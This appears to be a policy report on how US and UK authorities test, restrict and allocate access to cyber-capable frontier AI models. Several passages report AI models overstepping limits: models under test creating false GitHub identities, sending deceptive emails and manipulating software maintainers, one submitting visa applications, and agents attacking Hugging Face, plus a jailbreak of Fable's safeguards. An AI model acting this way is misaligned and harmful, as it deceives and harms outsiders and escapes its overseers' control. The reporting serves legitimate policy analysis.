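On 22 June, officials from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a three-page statement that comes close to a test of expertise without political power. According to the Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026), the agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked organisations to patch faulty software quickly and keep systems offline unless they needed a connection. They also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner and respond faster to incidents.

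Reuters called the statement "light on details" and mostly a repeat of core security advice. Repeating sound advice is reasonable, but a hospital that could not afford to replace its old machines before the statement still could not afterwards. Such advice does not commit any government to spend money or pass laws.

It is unclear whether the June statement had any effect. OpenAI's open letter in August gave a similar timescale, but many of its signatories had commercial reasons to sign. In December the NCSC advised reviewing old cyber-risk analyses, but the Zero Energy results came out the same day and are more likely than the June statement to have prompted that advice. No one outside Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can tell from November's attack whether the department had followed the June advice.

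A political decision in the same month had a more visible effect. Reuters reported that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos models, and that the company had to disable a version as a result. An advisory body could not have issued such an order. The decision was also hard to reconcile with the joint statement, because defenders abroad cannot protect themselves with a model that the US government has told Anthropic to withhold from them.

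### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he prefers for AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.
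- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency.

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

The group's members disagree about its purpose. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Michael is wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition, as is Sacks, who is not in the group. An expert committee could set out the evidence for each side, but it could not make the Treasury and the Pentagon follow one policy. That is a good argument for handling the dispute in a body that answers to the president. The risk is that the group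 will adopt whatever policy its factions can tolerate.

The Force took its first "action" before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the action. The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents.

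The first official meeting followed on 15 October. There the members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, explains. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives its three subjects:

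- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

This follows the usual arrangement, in which political leaders ask the questions and technical specialists answer them. But Sacks, who made the most effective objection to a longer review, was a co-chairman of that same council in June. He may now help write the assessment of whether the risk calls for a longer review.

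The members divided the remaining work among themselves. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of following up on the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that AI companies had signed in September. Michael took on a system for AI developers to warn the government early about incidents. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which reports the White House account of the meeting, also mentions a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

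The Justice Department responded quickly. A memorandum dated 13 October set up the department's own task force, whose duties include acting as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says that the task force will sort out overlaps between investigations and recommend enforcement priorities, although its impact "remains to be seen". A specialist inside the department might have seen the need for such a task force years earlier but been unable to create one.

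The task force met again on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December it met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also made a softer promise, that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

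Getting six competitors to accept the same dates was the most concrete result 49 days into the Force's 120. Engineers could have written the controls, but the August letter shows that firms left to themselves tend not to set deadlines. At the same meeting, officials overstepped on a technical question when they and the companies jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That view may be correct, but a White House statement is not evidence for it, and AI companies had made the discoveries.

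Another objection is that access to leaders favours large firms, as the guest list on 3 December illustrates. Amodei had met Wiles in April, and Sacks had put his case to Trump directly. A rural water company or the volunteer maintainer of a widely used program has no comparable access. Trump said that the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, and Kupor told Curi that he would begin with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Very few companies make the most capable models, so any serious attempt to control their release has to start with those companies. That justifies inviting them to discuss auditors, but it would not justify letting them decide how much risk a hospital should accept.

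Kupor denied that the administration was neglecting AI policy. He argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost at once and have unintended consequences, and he suggested that different agencies might end up regulating different uses of AI. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports another option, in which Clayton would let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also proposed that the task force prioritize the security of open-weight models and dialogue with China. American developers could not establish that dialogue by regulating themselves, and self-regulation would do little about open models built abroad.

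### The year 2000 problem

The earlier campaign to fix the Year 2000 computer problem offers an answer to Kupor's argument. Many twentieth-century programs stored a year as two digits. A program calculating the length of a loan from 1998 to 2003 might subtract 98 from 03 and get minus 95 years. Programmers knew how to correct such errors, but it was hard to find them all before 1 January 2000, especially in systems where the people who wrote them had often retired. Organisations also relied on their suppliers and utilities to find and correct errors in their own systems.

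In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and appointed John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to chair it. Representatives of the main federal agencies sat on the council and worked with trade associations in the industries they knew to survey how ready firms were. The council published summaries of the results, but it could not order a private company to repair anything.

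Legal risk kept many firms from telling customers that their products were ready for the year 2000, because the statement might be used against them in court if a product failed. Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act limited the use of readiness statements as evidence in civil lawsuits and made it harder to sue over honest mistakes in them, but it did not protect firms that knowingly made false statements. It also gave firms a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could work on repairs together, and kept confidential what they told the government in special surveys.

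The 1998 act is the strongest example of something that neither engineers nor companies could have supplied. It also weakens Kupor's case against legislation, because it changed only what a firm risked by talking and contained no technical standard that could go out of date. The Force discussed a similar protection for infrastructure operators in November.

Diplomacy mattered as well. The United Nations brought national coordinators together in December 1998, and the World Bank paid for a centre to help them share information. The United States and Russia each worried that a computer fault might look like a missile launch, so they arranged for Russian officers to sit beside American ones in Colorado over the new year and watch the same warning data, which no trade association could have agreed to.

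The year 2000 began with few serious failures, though a US intelligence satellite system temporarily lost some of its ability to process data. The US Commerce Department put the country's total bill at about $100 billion, and people began to ask whether the spending had been necessary. Italy and Russia had done much less and had not suffered noticeably more. Many American schools that had not finished their repairs opened in January without much trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been cheaper in most cases.

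Koskinen and others who defended the effort replied that the late starters depended less on computers and could use repairs that others had already worked out. A Russian office running American software, for example, received the American correction. If they were right, countries that spent little do not show what would have happened if everyone had spent little. The reply does less to justify spending by firms that paid consultants to check equipment that did not use dates. The money spent on old, custom-built systems in banks and government was probably worth it, and a good part of the rest probably was not.

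Waiting for things to break is a worse policy against attackers than against date errors, because attackers can choose their moment, hide, and spread to machines that nobody has repaired. But leaders who fund defences against cyber-capable AI should still expect the same argument afterwards about whether the work was needed, since a successful campaign can look like an unnecessary one.

Koskinen also had the advantage of a known deadline that nobody could postpone, which kept attention on the work until it was done. Clayton has no such deadline, because the danger from cyber-capable AI has no end date, and critics expect leaders to lose interest. AI was a volatile issue before the November midterm elections, and the Force kept meeting after the vote. That is some early evidence against the critics, but it covers only one month.

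A stronger reply is that leaders can use a brief period of attention to create duties that outlast it, as Trump did when he made the classified benchmarking process a standing task for the agencies. Legal protections also lapse unless legislators renew them. The Force met on 12 November to discuss sharing information about attacks, and the 2015 act that protects firms when they share it was due to expire the following month.

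## How do governments test models before release?

Officials in the United States and the United Kingdom test whatever models developers agree to share before release, but neither country requires developers to share them. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set a procedure for this voluntary testing of cyber-capable models. It gave the decisive role to the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

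### The procedure in the US order

The order's full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 describes a process that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA maintain a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of secret tests of a model's cyber skills.
2. The NSA's director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
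3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
4. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

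A developer can refuse at any of these points. Section 3(c) makes explicit that nothing in the procedure authorises compulsory licences, preclearance or permits.

The review can last up to 30 days and has no minimum length, so a firm that offered its model for two days would still be taking part. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer planning a month of restricted release might have to start the government's review two months before its public launch.

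The order also asks for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that somebody with authorised access leaks or steals the model), but leaves their content to the framework. An unreleased model would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign state. Yet under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate contract or another law to claim compensation. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in.

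The NSA knows how skilled attackers work and can handle secret tests. But military and intelligence hackers also use undisclosed flaws, the conflict of interest that worried Dean Ball. Ropes & Gray add that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, which already had a testing centre, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and the order does not require the NSA's director to consult it about the threshold.

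### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the official would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests and the threshold are classified, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) points out that the framework itself is not, and that the White House chose not to publish it.

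Officials presented the arrangement to companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Semafor noted that firms that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms.

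Nolan's sources and other press reports describe some of those terms. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible. They would hold each model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access to it.

Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, since a developer may change an early version a great deal before launch. But it leaves the developer less time to act on the findings.

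Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Chinese developers would probably not volunteer their models to the NSA, but American developers might.

There is no public list of participants. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The only publicly confirmed case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had reviewed the model, a process he called "productive", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He did not say how long the review lasted or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Astra launched only about a month after the August briefing,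 so a full 30-day review would have had to begin almost at once, or before the companies had seen the final terms.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might contain working attacks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that export controls have long handled this problem by publishing thresholds while keeping assessment methods classified. For encryption, the published threshold was key length.

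Hacking skill is harder to express as a number. If officials had set a public threshold in April that covered any model able to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, one model would have met it then and at least five by August. Officials would have needed to revise the threshold often, but even an outdated one would help a developer plan a release.

### Older agreements and the British approach

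The Commerce Department's testing centre was working with developers long before the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026. According to The Next Web, those three were among the firms already doing pre-release testing with the centre when Trump signed the order, and any firm in a hurry to launch could opt out of the new scheme.

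The centre was then called CAISI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues judge in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the government's role in testing is more institutionalised in Britain than under the US framework. Besides using simulated networks, UK AISI tests models on narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, which help testers see which skills a model lacks.

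| | Review under the US order | CAISSI's own testing | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Several agencies; the NSA sets the threshold | Commerce Department | UK government |
| How it gets closed models | Voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary access |
| Results | Unpublished | Published until mid-2026 | Often published |
| Annual budget | Not disclosed | $10–15 million | About $80–90 million |
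| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

For outsiders, the most useful difference between the British and American reviews of GPT-6 Astra is that UK AISI published its reports. They give the number of attempts, the conditions and the mistakes in the test network, so other specialists can dispute UK AISI's conclusions, which they cannot do with the American review.

### A release that changed under government pressure

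The clearest public case of the US government changing a model's release predates the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to a restricted group for two weeks before opening it more widely. Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

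The limited rollout was public, and Altman's memo supports the report that officials were involved in it. Outsiders cannot check which tests the officials relied on, what worried them, or whether OpenAI improved any safeguard during the two weeks. The episode is therefore decent evidence that government pressure can slow a release, but it only weakly supports the claim that government testing made a model safer.

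OpenAI had a recent reason to cooperate. That same month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell those users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days and suspects that developers complied with the informal reviews because resisting would have been worse for them.

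The testers cannot block a model, but other officials sometimes can, under existing legal powers that section 5(a) of the order leaves intact. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model has to consider those powers too.

### Kimi K3, a model its developer was about to give away

Testers need no special agreement to examine an open-weight model, but they have little prospect of delaying its release. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models this way. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1.

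Moonshot launched its successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. An early stage is reproducing a crash. Later ones include reading and writing memory at will and controlling what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any command.

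The second test was The Last Ones.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous open leader | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

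The exploit results are the best evidence that Kimi K3 trailed the leaders. The complete runs are less informative. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate as low as 26%, so these counts alone could not establish a gap. The average number of steps is better evidence than these counts because it also includes the failed attempts.

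UK AISI and CAISI also rated the models on a common scale, on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's rating is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings are based on more tasks covering more skills.

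Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers cannot do that. For an attacker without special access, a weaker model that cooperates may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Woodward and Rogoyski take the single complete run to mean that automated attacks against weakly defended networks are no longer limited to a few closed models.

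Testers can tell defenders what to expect from Kimi K3, but they can't make Moonshot change it. In July, they could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. AISI planned to test it on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. Other researchers can also test the public weights if they can afford the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running the model would take more.

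### Money, staff and time

The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the two budgets at $15 million and nearly $90 million. They add that American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. The budget comparisons leave out the NSA, which has its own specialists and computers, so they understate what the US government could spend on a classified review. They still show how little the US government has spent on testing whose results the public might see.

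The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was still filling in as director in November, when AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

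Supporters of this change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the end of publication would make it hard to detect.

A 30-day review is long enough to run a demanding test that already exists, particularly if the developer supplies enough computing power to run many copies of its model. If each ran for the median time, GPT-6 Astra's 11 attempts at Zero Energy would take almost 20 days one after another, or less than two days side by side. But Zero Energy took five months to build, so testers who found an unfamiliar ability on the first day of a review could not build a comparable test for it before the review ended.

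Tests of this kind can also harm outsiders. Nolan reports that during a UK AISI evaluation in July, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate volunteers who maintain software. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, which will use some of its testing budget and staff.

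A review just before release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how firms contain the models they are already running. Press reports suggest that the US framework would limit employees' access to a model under review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would partly restrict internal use for up to 30 days. The limit could equally apply to government staff, since the order calls for protection against insiders on the government's side.

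### Would a law have been better?

Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that a law would have taken longer. The agencies had a framework 60 days after the order, and OpenAI had put a major model through a review about a month later. Altman first testified to Congress in 2023 and expected it to create a basic framework for advanced AI, but it has not done so. Lee and Hedlin report that federal bills on incident reporting and on oversight of advanced models have stalled. The companies had also argued that compulsory testing would slow them down while their Chinese competitors faced no equivalent rule.

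The record supports the defenders' argument about speed. If the government had waited for Congress, it might have had no agreed procedure for reviewing GPT-6 Astra. But the need for speed does not explain the secrecy, since publishing an unclassified document takes little time. The argument also gets weaker each month that officials treat the voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move the work to a civilian agency, where the public could see and question it.

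Critics disagree about whether the scheme is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" conducted in private. Levi and colleagues note that firms that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. Other critics worry that firms can leave whenever a review becomes inconvenient.

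Both groups could be right about different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington, as the events of June showed. A developer with no government business and few foreign customers would risk much less by refusing a review, and the public might never learn of the refusal.

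## Who gets early use of the strongest models, and who decides?

A developer that has tested a cyber-capable model has to decide who may use it first. Anthropic faced that choice with Mythos Preview in April, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company was cautious. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

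After a public launch, attackers and software makers would have started looking for such flaws on the same day. Makers have to repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Restricted release gives the makers some time to search alone.

Selective access also makes commercial sense for developers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that it lets them charge for their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills from criminals, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public at the time. If Anthropic had withheld its model from everyone, it would have earned nothing from it and defenders would have got no help.

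### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits presumably cost the company less than their face value, because it set the price. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

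In return, partners agreed to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. They also agreed to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", which allows a partner to withhold everything on legal advice. Anthropic made a firmer commitment to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed, and it published a first update after 45 days.

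On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet the company's security requirements before receiving access.

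That test is a sensible way to allocate a few places, but no rural hospital could pass it. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic applied it fairly because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the company declined to name the new members.

### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners counted most of these themselves. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which also tested the model, fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither firm had much reason to exaggerate the faults in its own code. But Mozilla's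 comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the firm may have searched harder the second time.

Outside checking was most extensive for open-source software. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202. This projection assumes that the 1,752 were typical, which they may not have been if the reviewers began with the most convincing reports.

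In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the programme a "fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but it is harder to see why it could not publish a count of flaws for each partner.

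The two sides disagree less than they appear to about how the models compare. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and claims that Mythos Preview is better mainly at finding the subtlest ones and turning flaws into exploits. UK AISI's tests on simulated networks support the view that Mythos Preview was ahead at attacking. So do two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic supported the development of both.

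### How defenders qualify

OpenAI took a different route at first. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and gave vetted researchers and organisations a version with fewer of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to hunt for bugs, study malware and take attackers' tools apart. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that OpenAI also decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. Defenders may also use an OpenAI model through partner firms in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, without applying to OpenAI.

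Anthropic soon adopted the same two-tier design. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is built on the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but its safeguards pass risky questions to an older, weaker model. A manager at the company told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would divert some legitimate security work. Since then, deciding who gets early access has largely meant deciding whose requests the safeguards will let through.

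In October Anthropic replaced its informal selection with a published application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
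| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual proves their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. An organisation gives its registration details and describes its security work. Firms that want Red Team Access must also show competence, for example through testers' certificates or a published record of flaws they have found.

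Approved users must protect their accounts to a set standard, and most must let Anthropic keep their data for a time so that it can look for misuse. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately agrees to let it do work for clients. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These rules are more open than Glasswing's because applicants can read them, but they still favour organisations with security staff. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login methods and bars long-lived access keys. These requirements are good practice, but a clinic without a security team may find them harder to meet than a bank does.

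### How Washington came to share the choice

Anthropic announced its first partners while it was still discussing the model with American officials. When it tried to admit more firms, the White House reportedly held up the expansion. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) say in *The Next Mythos Moments* that officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason. In a shortage, each new user leaves less capacity for the others, which included government agencies, whether or not anyone misuses the model.

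By June the two sides had apparently reached some understanding. Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close work with the US government and others. CyberScoop reported that Trump signed Executive Order 14409 hours after Anthropic announced the expansion. Under the order, the developer of a covered model and the government choose the model's early users together.

Choosing early users jointly has practical advantages. Officials know which power stations and payment systems are most critical to the country, while a developer can judge which applicants are likely to use the model well. But a joint decision makes it harder to tell who is responsible when a utility asks why it was left out, and the secrecy of the framework makes this harder still.

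Government influence over access has since grown. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let officials approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and it moved the Glasswing members into that tier in October. Foreign organisations that need the most permissive access may therefore have to satisfy a government they do not answer to.

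### The June directive

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. This went much further than helping to choose partners, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

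The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its accompanying regulations, which let the department tell a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators thought this was the first time officials had enforced export controls against the use of a running model. Customers abroad who use Fable receive answers to their questions but not a copy of the model, and the United States had not generally treated such remote use as an export.

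The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon had alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak that day. Amazon's cloud division was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Claude, so it had no obvious interest in the models being withdrawn.

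Accounts of the jailbreak differ. Anthropic said it amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Woodward and Rogoyski refer to reports that the jailbreak exposed far more, including the ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Officials published no criteria for their decision, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

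Even if the jailbreak was serious, it was odd to restrict access by nationality. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the directive didn't restrict Americans. In practice, everyone lost access because Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide. Some businesses that relied on the models for daily work had to stop in the middle of a task.

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress". About 100 American organisations reportedly regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both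 models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day. Fable came back with tighter safeguards, so the pressure did change the product, though whether it made anyone safer depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It asked for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that getting through the actual process depended at least as much on good relations with the administration as on safety. The company's dispute with the Pentagon in March makes that suspicion reasonable, though nobody has proved it.

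### Testers outside the United States

UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch, alongside the US government and private firms. The Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing unreleased frontier models. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

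Infosecurity Magazine, which reported his speech, gives no reason or start date for the block. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the block probably came after that or did not cover every model. The institute also published results on GPT-6 Astra in late September, though it may have run those tests some time before.

The interruption also mattered outside Britain. American officials do not publish their reviews under the order, so UK AISI is the main independent source of detailed results on new American models. If Washington stops those tests, buyers elsewhere may have to rely on the developer's claims about what a model can do. UK AISI has since resumed testing, but its access still depends on American consent.

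### What other countries have tried

Governments outside the United States began by asking the developers for access. By early June, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU after talks and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA was still negotiating its terms.

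The wider expansion covered countries already on good terms with Washington. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list that the Financial Times obtained from a person familiar with the plans. The list names 14 countries, including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America.

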